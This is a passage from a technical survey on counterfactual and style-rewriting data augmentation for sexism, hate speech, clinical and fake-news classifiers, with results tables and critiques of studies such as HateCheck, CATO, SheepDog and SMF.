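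| Source of edits | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| People | 92.7 | – | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| CGG | 61.4 | 46.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| FIZLE | 79.9 | 72.5 | 36.9 | 40.3 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 91.9 | 73.5 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| iFlip, six kinds of feedback | 87.9–93.1 | 77.9–81.8 | 37.4–40.4 | 37.5–44.1 |

Results still differ by task. Generated edits from iFlip matched human edits on film reviews, but on inference they raised accuracy only slightly at best, and edits of the premise always lowered it. Human edits of the hypothesis raised accuracy by 17.5 points, so the weak inference results are at least partly due to the generated edits and not to the task alone. Some of the gains on reviews and news may also come from having more training data, since in both 2026 experiments the augmented training set was twice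 the size of the one it was compared with. The same kind of comparison made edits look useful for inference in 2020.

CGG's results also show that edits can change a classifier's prediction and still be poor training data. CGG's edits changed the prediction for 88.5% of film reviews, compared with 58.5% for FIZLE's, but training on them cut accuracy by more than 16 points, while training on FIZLE's raised it slightly. If a classifier relies on a feature of style such as swearing, removing the swearing may be enough to change its prediction, and a procedure like iFlip would stop there. The new text would enter the training set labelled harmless even if it were just as hostile as before, and would train the classifier to label hostile text as harmless when it is polite.

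In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train the language model to make better edits. They sample several edits of each text, rank them by whether they change the model's own prediction and how little of the text they alter, and train the model to prefer the best edit to the worst. Success still means a changed prediction, and for Gemma3-4B the average success rate across seven languages rose from 62% to 68% on SIB200 and from 53% to 60% on a collection of Bible verses.

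*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) applies stricter checks to edits of reviews that judge several things at once, such as a laptop's battery and its screen. An edit must reverse the opinion of one and preserve the opinion of the other. It must also stay close to the original in meaning and wording, read fluently and not contradict itself. Changing "The trackpad is nice and smooth" to "The trackpad is poor and smooth" fails because the new sentence both criticises and praises the trackpad. In moderation, preserving everything except the target would mean checking that the edited post keeps the tone and dialect of the original.

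## Minimal edits tested on sexism and hate speech detection

Training on label-flipping edits helps sexism and hate speech classifiers handle posts from new sources, but it often makes them wrongly flag more posts that mention women or minorities. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that Sen and colleagues published between 2021 and 2023. None varied style directly, though a few of their tests come close to doing so.

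### The edited posts

All three studies use the same two collections of edits. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) created the first for *Call me sexist, but*. They based a definition of sexism on psychologists' questionnaires about sexist attitudes and relabelled several sets of tweets to match it. They then paid crowdworkers 20 cents per edit to remove the sexism from sexist posts with as few changes as possible. For example, a worker could make "women are usually not as smart as men" harmless by deleting "not" or by replacing "smart" with "tall". Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist. Nobody edited harmless posts to make them sexist, so all the edited posts are harmless.

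Under this definition, a post can be sexist because of its phrasing alone. "Basic bitch" counts as sexist even though it states no opinion about women. Style therefore partly determines the label in this collection, and workers had to change it when they removed sexist phrasing.

The second collection, from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), covers hate speech. Twenty trained annotators wrote posts meant to fool a classifier, which was retrained on the new posts after each of four rounds. The collection has 41,255 posts, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the posts were label-flipping edits of the other half. Annotators often changed the target (from "black people" to "the local council"), negated an attack, turned hostility into praise, or quoted a hateful statement to comment on it. A second annotator checked every edit.

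### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong, which an overall score does not show. It contains 3,728 short test cases, most of them written from templates in which only the group or the slur changes. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". The researchers left out humour because people disagree too much about whether a joke is hateful.

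They trained BERT on two collections of tweets and tested Perspective, the toxicity classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on the tests closest to style and on some of the hardest ones.

| Test | Correct label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| Harmless profanity | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
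| Hate phrased as a question | Hateful | 80.7 | 75.0 | 99.3 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

Harmless swearing caused almost no errors. For the BERT classifiers, this is probably because both training collections included offensive tweets labeled as not hateful, so swearing did not reveal the label. Slurs, negation and quotation caused far more errors. Label-flipping edits should help with these cases, because an edit can keep the hostile words while changing whether the sentence is hateful.

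### Accuracy on posts from other sources

In the 2021 study, Sen and colleagues compared classifiers trained only on original posts with classifiers trained on the same number of posts, but with some originals replaced by edited posts. For hate speech, edits made up half of the mixed training set. For sexism, the mixed set was half original sexist posts, a quarter original harmless posts and a quarter edits. The test sets contained no edits. The new sources were a dataset from a research competition on sexism detection and a set of tweets about immigrants and women. The table gives macro F1.

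| Task | Classifier | Same collection: originals only | With edits | New source: originals only | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Training on minimally edited texts lowered scores on the original collection and raised them on the new source in every case. Sexism detection benefited most, although even the better classifier was far less accurate on the new source than on the original collection. The study also covered film reviews, where BERT's score on a new source rose only from 0.83 to 0.85.

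Sen and colleagues then asked which edits were responsible. They call an edit construct-driven if it changes words tied directly to the concept the classifier is meant to detect. For sexism, these are gendered words, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". For hate speech, they are names of groups and slurs. All other edits, including those that add or remove a negation, are construct-agnostic. They sorted the edits with word lists and manually checked 100 pairs, of which 89 were sorted correctly.

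Of the sexism edits, 79% changed a gendered word. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed a group name or slur, while 55% changed emotive words and 16% involved negation (an edit can count in more than one category). The researchers trained BERT with each type separately and with an equal mixture, with edits making up 10% to 20% of the training data. On data from new sources, construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, and the mixture worked best for hate speech.

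Sen and colleagues ranked words by their weights in the logistic regression to see what the classifiers had learned. Without edits, the strongest indicators of sexism included incidental words such as "football". With edits, more of the strongest indicators were gendered words, which Sen and colleagues took as a sign that the classifier relied less on shortcuts. But mentioning women is not sexist in itself, so the edits may have replaced one shortcut with another that happens to work on more datasets.

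### More false alarms about women and minorities

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They trained the same kinds of classifier and tested them on posts from the new sources that contained gendered words or group names. They also used HateCheck, limited to sentences about women for the sexism classifiers. Each cell in the table gives the result without edits and then with them. The miss rate is the share of sexist or hateful posts that the classifier failed to flag.

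| Task and classifier | Test posts | Macro F1 | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | New source | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| | HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | New source | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| | HateCheck | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |
| Hate speech, BERT | New source | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
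| | HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | New source | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
| | HateCheck | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |

Macro F1 rose in all eight comparisons, but so did the false positive rate in seven of them. Part of the improvement in F1 came from flagging more posts. On HateCheck's sentences about women, BERT trained without edits flagged 43% of the sexist sentences and 32% of the harmless ones. With edits, it flagged 59% and 49%. It was no better at telling the two apart, but its F1 rose because 73% of these sentences are sexist. On the new source, part of the improvement did come from telling the two apart better, as the gap between the shares of sexist and harmless posts flagged grew from 20 to 30 percentage points.

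Whether a moderator would welcome the change depends on how common sexism is. In the new-source test set, 53% of the posts were sexist. Suppose instead that 50 of every 1,000 posts with gendered words are sexist, and that the error rates stay the same. BERT trained without the edits would catch 18 of the 50 and wrongly flag 152 harmless posts. BERT trained with them would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 352. The extra false alarms would fall on people who mention women or minorities, including people describing abuse they have received.

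The word weights that Samory and colleagues report suggest how this happens. They trained a logistic regression on older tweets, with and without edits. Adding edits raised the weight of "girl" as a sign of sexism from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80. "Women" joined the five strongest signs, with a weight of 3.19. "People" became a stronger sign that a post was harmless, moving from −1.11 to −1.77. Workers often made a post harmless by removing the reference to gender, so the harmless half of a pair tended to be the one without "women", which is the same problem as with the deleted swear word.

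If the editor negates the statement instead, both halves of the pair contain "women", and the classifier has to use the rest of the sentence. That is probably why mixing the two types of edit helps. It also fits Joshi and He's account of incomplete edits, in which a classifier learns to ignore whatever the editors leave unchanged. Sen and colleagues found that, for both tasks, false positive rates on HateCheck were highest after training on construct-driven edits alone. For hate speech, an equal mixture of the two types reduced the rate without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on posts from the new sources.

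The same pattern appeared more weakly on test posts with gendered words from the original sexism collection. The logistic regression flagged 35% of the harmless ones as sexist after training on construct-driven edits, 25% after training on the mixture and 23% after training on the other edits. For BERT the three figures were 29%, 25% and 27%.

### The classifier that improved on both measures

BERT trained on hate speech edits was the exception, because on HateCheck it caught more hate and raised fewer false alarms. Sen and colleagues found that it correctly classified some friendly statements about minorities that BERT without edits got wrong, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". They point out that more than half of the hate speech edits changed emotive words. The classifier had therefore seen many pairs in which the group stayed the same but the attitude towards it was reversed. Few of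 the sexism edits did this.

This explanation is plausible, but the training data also resembled the test. Before the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave their annotators a list of known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers to exploit, and HateCheck tests for many of the same weaknesses. Typical edits included "It's wonderful having gay people round here" and "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", which are close to HateCheck's tests of positive statements and negated hate. Vidgen and colleagues warn of this overlap, and although they found no exact matches, 21 entries matched when they ignored capital letters and punctuation.

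The last classifier they trained before adding any edits correctly labeled about 67% of the harmless sentences in HateCheck, and their final one correctly labeled about 93%. The later rounds of training data also included new unedited posts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the edits alone.

On real tweets from the new source that mentioned identity groups, the same BERT classifier's false positive rate rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Whatever it had learned about praise and negation was enough for short, clear test sentences but did not prevent more false alarms on ordinary posts.

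### Edits by people and by language models

Human editing is slow and exposes the editors to a lot of abusive text, so automating it would be useful. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared the human edits with those of three programs: Polyjuice, the generator described earlier; Flan-T5, an openly available language model; and ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. The prompts for Flan-T5 and ChatGPT closely followed the human editors' instructions.

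The programs did not produce a usable edit for every post. For the 1,244 sexist originals, ChatGPT produced 1,242, Flan-T5 1,141 and Polyjuice 691. To keep these gaps from affecting the results, the researchers drew training sets of equal size for every method, with the same share of edits (half for hate speech, a quarter for sexism). They trained RoBERTa on originals only, on originals with edits from each source, and on originals with a mixture of human and automatic edits. They tested the models on data from three new sources for sexism and four for hate speech, as well as on HateCheck.

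Human edits gave the best average score outside the original collection for hate speech, while the mixture of human and automatic edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came closest to human ones, and edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were much less useful. The differences between the main methods were statistically significant in all but one of the repeated runs.

To find out why, the researchers measured how learnable each edit was. Their measure, pointwise V-information, compares two classifiers, one that reads the text and one that has to guess the label without it:

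PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label)

When both labels are equally common, guessing gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.5, so the score is about 1 if the text makes that label certain and 0 if the text doesn't help predict it. A negative score means the text points towards the other label, which is often a sign that the recorded label is wrong. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women". The edited sentence entered the training set as non-sexist and scored −1.91, so the classifier gave that label a probability of about 13%.

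Training on a mixture of human and automatic edits also made posts from new sources more learnable, raising their average score from −0.05 to 0.10 for sexism and from −0.19 to 0.17 for hate speech. Among the edits, those by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice scored lowest.

Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each program for each task without seeing the originals. They judged that 57% of the automatic sexism edits and 70% of the automatic hate speech edits had failed to change the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, which implies averages of about 79% and 84% for the other two programs, Polyjuice and Flan-T5. Those two typically changed only two or three words, often not the ones that mattered. Some of ChatGPT's failures were refusals, including one that began "No transformation provided as it is not appropriate" and entered the training data as an example of hate speech.

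Sen and colleagues therefore compared checked human edits with unchecked automatic ones. They skipped the check on purpose, because checking labels by hand would cancel much of the saving from automation. But the results don't show whether ChatGPT's edits would have matched human ones once the failures were removed. ChatGPT's edits came second even with so many wrong labels, which suggests that the gap might have been small.

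ChatGPT could also classify the posts directly when given instructions and a few examples. It often did better than the trained classifiers, especially on HateCheck, but it did poorly on a sexism dataset from 2023. Sen and colleagues suspect that the older test sets were in its training data.

### Indirect evidence about style

If training on edits makes a classifier ignore incidental wording, replacing some words with synonyms should affect it less. The 2021 study tested this using a program that replaced words while the label stayed the same. For both sexism and film reviews, BERT's macro F1 fell by 0.04 with edits in the training data and by 0.06 without them. For hate speech, it fell from 0.93 to 0.85 with edits and from 0.98 to 0.96 without them, which contradicts Sen and colleagues' conclusion that edits neither help nor hinder on this test.

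One possible reason is that training on thousands of pairs in which one or two words reverse the label teaches a classifier to give too much weight to individual words, including those that a synonym can replace. The test is rough, because automatic synonym replacement sometimes changes a sentence's meaning or tone. Still, the results don't support the idea that label-flipping edits alone make hate speech classifiers less sensitive to wording.

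Samory and colleagues report more encouraging results. BERT trained with edits was better at distinguishing sexist from non-sexist posts when both were rude. In their logistic regression, "rt", which marks a retweet, was the third-strongest sign of sexism before the edits and was no longer among the top five afterwards. "rt" is a Twitter convention unrelated to sexism, so editors had no reason to remove it. Edits are supposed to reduce a classifier's reliance on such features of style even when nobody has identified them.

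Another of their results shows why such a correction is needed. Perspective's toxicity score did worse at finding sexist tweets than a rule that flagged every tweet with a gendered word. It responded to aggressive phrasing and missed sexism in a neutral or friendly tone. HateCheck could show whether edits help with tone, but the 2022 study reports only overall scores on it, and harmless profanity was already its easiest test.

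ChatGPT's edits show how the method can make a classifier rely more on style. They changed 12 to 15 words on average, while human edits changed two to seven, and many of ChatGPT's edits changed the register as well as the content. To make "no woman should be a president" harmless, ChatGPT wrote two formal sentences about not disqualifying anyone based on gender. To make harmless posts hateful, it often added crude insults. The five hate speech edits that were easiest to learn all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy", though one of them was about the coronavirus and attacked nobody. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to associate polite, official language with harmless posts and crude language with hateful ones, which is the association the edits were meant to break.

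### Newer models

Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, and some recent work adds the checks that the automatic edits lacked. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses one language model to judge each edit and a stronger one to try once to correct any that fail, then discards those that fail again. These edits are meant to change a shortcut feature of a text rather than its label, but the same procedure could catch refusals and trivial changes in label-flipping edits.

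Fluent edits are not necessarily better training data. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares three ways of generating counterfactual Dutch sentences for training. A language model wrote the most grammatical sentences, but they did not make the classifier fairer. The other two methods did, even though they sometimes produced sentences that made no sense. All three methods slightly improved F1, possibly because they enlarged the training set.

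Newer models also depend less on minimal edits to do well on HateCheck. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 still misjudged 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, but only 6% of those with harmless profanity. By November 2026, the four language models that Wang and Song tested had an overall balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on HateCheck, compared with about 0.71 for BERT without edits and 0.90 with them in the 2022 study. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of this progress may reflect familiarity with the test.

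Some specialised moderation tools have not improved as much. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested several on posts in which members of a group use a slur for themselves, and the guard model WildGuard flagged every post as harmful. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which uses texts written by language models, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

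## Rewriting a text in another writer's style

Researchers can also do the reverse of a label-flipping edit by rewriting a text as another writer would have written it, keeping the content, and training on both versions with the same label. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, explain when this is justified and propose a method called CATO. Their main example is hospital notes, where the label is the patient's condition and the style is that of the caregiver who wrote the note. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier trained at one hospital may learn to recognise the caregiver instead of the condition.

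In the earlier example of 200 posts, a rewriter would make a polite version of every post with swearing and add swearing to every polite post. Each new version keeps the original's label, so the 80 toxic posts with swearing gain 80 toxic polite versions, and the 20 harmless ones gain 20 harmless polite versions. Each style then has 100 toxic and 100 harmless posts, the same balance that complete label-flipping edits produce. Unlike label-flipping edits, this method requires somebody to know which style matters and be able to imitate it.

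### The graph and the augmented risk

The graph has four variables: the condition Y, the caregiver C, the note X, and X*, which is all the information about the condition that the caregiver's style does not affect. The condition affects X*, and X* and the caregiver together produce the note, so the graph is anti-causal, with X* as the style-free part of the text. The caregiver and the condition are also associated, and only this association may change from one setting to another. Feder and colleagues assume that X* can always be recovered from the note, which means that no caregiver's style hides this information.

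In an ideal population, every caregiver would be equally likely to treat every condition. The best classifier for that population also has the best worst-case accuracy over all the settings that the graph allows, and its accuracy is the same in each. However, all these settings have the same caregivers treating different patients. The method is meant for use at new hospitals, which have new caregivers, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there.

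CATO imitates the ideal population by minimising the augmented risk:

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of notes, K the number of caregivers, ℓ the prediction loss and h the classifier, while x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of what caregiver c would have written about patient i. Every note appears in K versions, all with the patient's true label yᵢ, and the original caregiver's version is the original note. If the estimates were perfect, the expected value of this average would equal the loss in the ideal population.

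The right penalty on a classifier's scores depends on whether the text causes the label (causal data) or the label causes the text (anti-causal data), which is often unclear in content moderation. Rewriting doesn't require knowing the direction. Feder and colleagues cite a proof that, in both cases, training on true counterfactuals finds the best invariant classifier if the association between style and label is purely spurious.

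### Mistaking content for style

Suppose caregiver A mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, while caregiver B rarely records them. A program that has learned A's style only from A's notes may treat high readings as part of that style and add one when it rewrites one of B's notes, although nobody took that reading. Similarly, if the regulars on a forum mostly attack immigrants, a program that imitates them may add an attack to a harmless post.

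CATO's remedy is to give the program auxiliary data M, such as the vital signs in the patient's health record. The finished classifier does not need these data. The method relies on an assumption called strong ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding:

X(c) ⊥ C given M

This means that among patients with the same auxiliary data, knowing who wrote the note gives no information about what caregiver c would have written. Each caregiver must also have treated some patients of every kind. The distribution of the notes that c would write about all patients is then

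P(X(c)) = Σₘ P(X | C = c, M = m) P(M = m)

For example (with invented numbers), half of a hospital's patients have high blood pressure, but 90% of clinician A's patients do. A records a blood pressure reading for every patient with high blood pressure and for 20% of the others. Readings therefore appear in 92% of A's actual notes (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2), but they would appear in only 60% if A treated all the hospital's patients (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2). A rewriter that matches the 92% rate across all the hospital's patients will invent readings.

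The assumption fails if A gets the patients who look sickest and no record shows how sick they look. For social media posts, the auxiliary data would probably have to cover the topic, the target and whatever the post was replying to.

### Two ways to estimate the missing text

The simpler version of CATO puts matched examples in a prompt:

1. Choose a text and a writer who did not write it.
2. Find texts by that writer with similar auxiliary data. These data include the label, so the matched texts have the same label as the original.
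3. Ask a language model to rewrite the original in the style of the matched texts.
4. Add the result to the training set with the original's label.

Because the matched notes are about similar patients, they should contain blood pressure readings about as often as the rewritten note ought to.

The other version adapts difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate the effect of a policy from data before and after a change. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the notes, so nobody has to write any text. For each patient, it needs a progress note written during the stay and the discharge summary.

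1. Take the embedding of the patient's progress note.
2. Find another patient with similar auxiliary data, such as medications and lab results, and the same first caregiver, whose discharge summary was written by caregiver c.
3. Subtract the embedding of that other patient's progress note from the embedding of their discharge summary.
4. Add the difference to the first patient's progress note, and use the result as the estimated discharge summary, with the first patient's label.

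If embeddings had only two numbers, the first patient's progress note might be (0.2, 0.9), and the other patient's two notes might be (0.3, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.6). The other patient's notes differ by (0.5, −0.1), and adding this difference to the first patient's progress note gives an estimate of (0.7, 0.8).

This version requires a second assumption, constant effect:

xᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + ρ(c, mᵢ)

The method assumes that the change ρ from the progress note to c's summary depends on the caregiver and the auxiliary data, but on nothing else about the patient. If the other patient caught an infection in hospital, ρ would include the infection, and the method would add it to the first patient's text. Matching patients on medications and lab results makes this less likely. Few hate speech corpora have anything like an earlier note on the same case, so the prompt is more practical for moderation.

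### Reweighting

Reweighting aims for the same ideal population without any new text. It multiplies the loss on each example by

w = P(Y = y) P(C = c) / P(Y = y, C = c)

so that combinations of style and label that are rarer than they would be by chance count for more. In the 200 posts, half are toxic and half contain swearing, so the numerator is always 0.25. Toxic posts with swearing make up 40% of the total and get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Toxic polite posts make up 10% and get a weight of 2.5. The 80 common posts and the 20 rare ones then both count as 50.

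The weights become extreme when style almost determines the label. The last column of the table is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted posts would be as informative as the weighted ones.

| Toxic share with swearing / polite | Weight of a common post | Weight of a rare post | Rare posts in 200 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.625 | 2.5 | 40 | 128 |
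| 99% / 1% | 0.505 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

In the second row, one polite but toxic post and one harmless post with swearing carry half the total weight. Anything peculiar about those two posts, such as their topic, could strongly affect the classifier.

Feder and colleagues give an error bound for reweighting that also gets worse as style and label become more dependent. Their printed measure of dependence compares the two distributions in the wrong order, so at 99/1 it gives a factor of 1.96 instead of 25.3.

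Rewriting needs fewer rare cases, because a handful of toxic polite posts may be enough to show a language model what such posts sound like. But it still needs some, because a caregiver who never treated a condition has no notes on it to match.

### What the error bound requires of the rewrites

For training on rewrites, the bound on the error in the ideal population is a sum of four terms:

- the error on the augmented training set;
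- a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N;
- the distance between the rewrites and what each caregiver would really have written, averaged over caregivers;
- the extra error, in the ideal population, of the classifier that is best for the rewrites.

The last two terms disappear when the rewrites are perfect. If the rewrites are flawed, collecting more notes does not shrink these terms, so with enough data, reweighting should outperform flawed rewriting. N is the number of original notes, so eight versions of each note do not count as eight times as much data.

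The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to any set of texts. This is a very strict measure. If every rewrite had perfect spelling and every real note had a typo, the distance would be 1, its maximum, and the bound would be useless even for a classifier that ignored spelling. Feder and colleagues mention that other distances give tighter bounds. As a practical check, they suggest comparing the rewrites with held-out notes that the same caregiver wrote about similar patients.

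### Results on hospital notes, reviews and simulated data

For the clinical experiments, the researchers trained on MIMIC-III (more than two million notes from one Boston hospital) and tested on notes from other hospitals. They used difference-in-differences. In one task, identifying medical conditions in the notes, CATO improved out-of-domain precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, compared with ordinary training. Reweighting, distribution-matching penalties and invariant risk minimization also helped, but less.

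The gains were smaller in a second task, finding private information that remained in notes after names, dates and other identifiers were removed. "Naive augmentation" means having a language model write additional examples without any matching.

| Training method | F1, same hospital | F1, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
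| Reweighting and a distribution-matching penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| CATO | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Naive augmentation performed best at the original hospital and worst at other hospitals, so a test at the original hospital alone would have favoured the wrong method. The other hospitals differ in their patients and record systems as well as their caregivers, so these results do not isolate the effect of style.

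The researchers tested the prompt version on short restaurant reviews. GPT-4 rewrote the reviews, and a logistic regression predicted whether the rating was at least 3 out of 5. The "style" feature was whether a review mentioned food, which they used as a sign of how descriptive the reviewer was. They selected reviews so that this feature had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating in the training data but not in the test data.

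| Training method | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, data with the spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Rewriting one of two reviews with matching ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO did best, but it also added the most reviews (2,537, compared with 1,000 and 926 for the two other kinds of augmentation). Mentioning food is also closer to content than to style, since a reviewer's opinion of the food is part of the reason for the rating. The paper's example prompt has GPT-4 make a review's scores match those of a comparison review, with no mention of style.

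A simulation with eight writers and 600 training examples tested how good the rewrites have to be. A perfect rewrite changed the old writer's average style to the new writer's, and a corrupted rewrite made only part of this change. Corruption did more harm when writer and label were strongly associated, but reweighting was better only when the corruption was severe. In another simulation with a strong association, reweighting overtook rewrites that made 20% of the change once there was enough training data, as the bound predicts. Rewrites that made 30% of the change reached an accuracy of 0.849 with 1,999 examples, compared with a best possible accuracy of 0.934.

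This kind of corruption leaves some of the old style in place but never changes the content. The simulation therefore shows that an incomplete change of style is tolerable, but it does not test the effect of content errors such as invented blood pressure readings.

### News articles in a different tone

Matching requires examples of the target style, but a language model can imitate many styles without being given any. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used this ability to train a fake news detector called SheepDog. For each training article, GPT-3.5 wrote one version in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in a lurid tone ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). Training rewarded correct predictions on the original and similar predictions across all three versions. SheepDog also learned to predict the reasons GPT-3.5 gave for considering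 an article fake.

For the test, GPT-3.5 rewrote real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake ones in the style of CNN. The table gives macro F1 in per cent on three collections.

| Test articles | Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | RoBERTa | 87.40 | 74.05 | 82.12 |
| Restyled | RoBERTa | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |
| Restyled | SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
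| Restyled | SheepDog without rewrites | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the rewrites. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and the test versions, but SheepDog still scored 81.87 on the restyled LUN articles when LLaMA2-13B replaced GPT-3.5 as its language model. The improvement therefore does not seem to come mainly from SheepDog fitting GPT-3.5's prose.

SheepDog also did better on the original LUN articles, scoring 93.04. Wu and colleagues say this is because the publishers in the LUN test set do not appear in the training set. If so, the result would be good evidence that the method works on unfamiliar house styles. But they also report splitting LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets.

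### When tone and truth point in opposite directions

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven misinformation detectors on 16 datasets. They used the language model Llama 3 to rewrite the texts with a chosen sentiment, tone or vocabulary. In training, the chosen feature always matched the label, so that, for instance, all true items were formal and all false ones informal. The test reversed this pairing, so a detector that relied only on tone would get every test item wrong.

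BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8% when the feature was tone (formal or informal), to 9.1% for sentiment and to 7.0% for word choice (simple or complex). Three detectors designed to resist bias reached only 6.8% to 17.0%. Another model, DeBERTa, became better at classifying sentiment on two unrelated datasets after training on the version with altered sentiment.

These figures show which cue a detector relies on when two cues fit the training data equally well. They do not predict how far accuracy would fall on a real platform, where tone and truth are only loosely related. Wan and colleagues also ran a milder test. They left the texts unchanged and split each dataset to reverse the natural association between subjective style and falsehood. DeBERTa's accuracy was lower than with a random training set of the same size on eight of the 16 datasets, the same on five and higher on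 three.

Two language models that classified the texts without task-specific training were barely affected. They were not trained on the misleading data, and their accuracy started at only 53.9% and 58.8%, though the paper attributes their stability to a deeper understanding of the texts.

The paper's remedy, SMF, uses a language model to rewrite every text, both before training and before classification. SMF tries to remove stylistic differences, so it is closer to blindness, which replaces all identity terms with one placeholder, than to CATO, which shows the classifier both styles. The rewrite can be a paraphrase, a summary of the facts, or a version with a neutral value of the feature. The table gives BERT's average accuracy in per cent.

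| Feature reversed in the test | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Writer's supposed age | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Writer's supposed gender | 74.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

Paraphrasing recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy for tone and 80% for word choice. For sentiment, even the best version left accuracy at 40%, so BERT evidently still relied on surviving traces of the original sentiment. Rewriting the text twice worked better. On a dataset of tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa's accuracy with reversed sentiment was 44.8% for neutral versions, 58.0% for summaries, and 69.2% when Llama 3's texts were neutralised and then summarised.

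Age and gender had little effect because Llama 3 failed to imitate them. Three experts tried to identify which feature it had added. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the right answer was 0.902 for sentiment, tone and word choice, but 0.035 for age and gender. Asking a model to write like an older person is apparently not enough to produce a recognisable style, which is a point in favour of CATO's matched examples. SMF had nothing to remove and made the classifiers slightly less accurate, probably because some rewrites damaged the content.

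### Errors that the rewriter adds

A language model leaves its own traces in whatever it rewrites, such as corrected typos. In the example of 200 posts, these traces can bring back the association that the rewrites were supposed to remove. The polite half of the enlarged training set looks like this:

| Polite posts | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 20 | 80 |
| Rewrites of posts with swearing | 80 | 20 |

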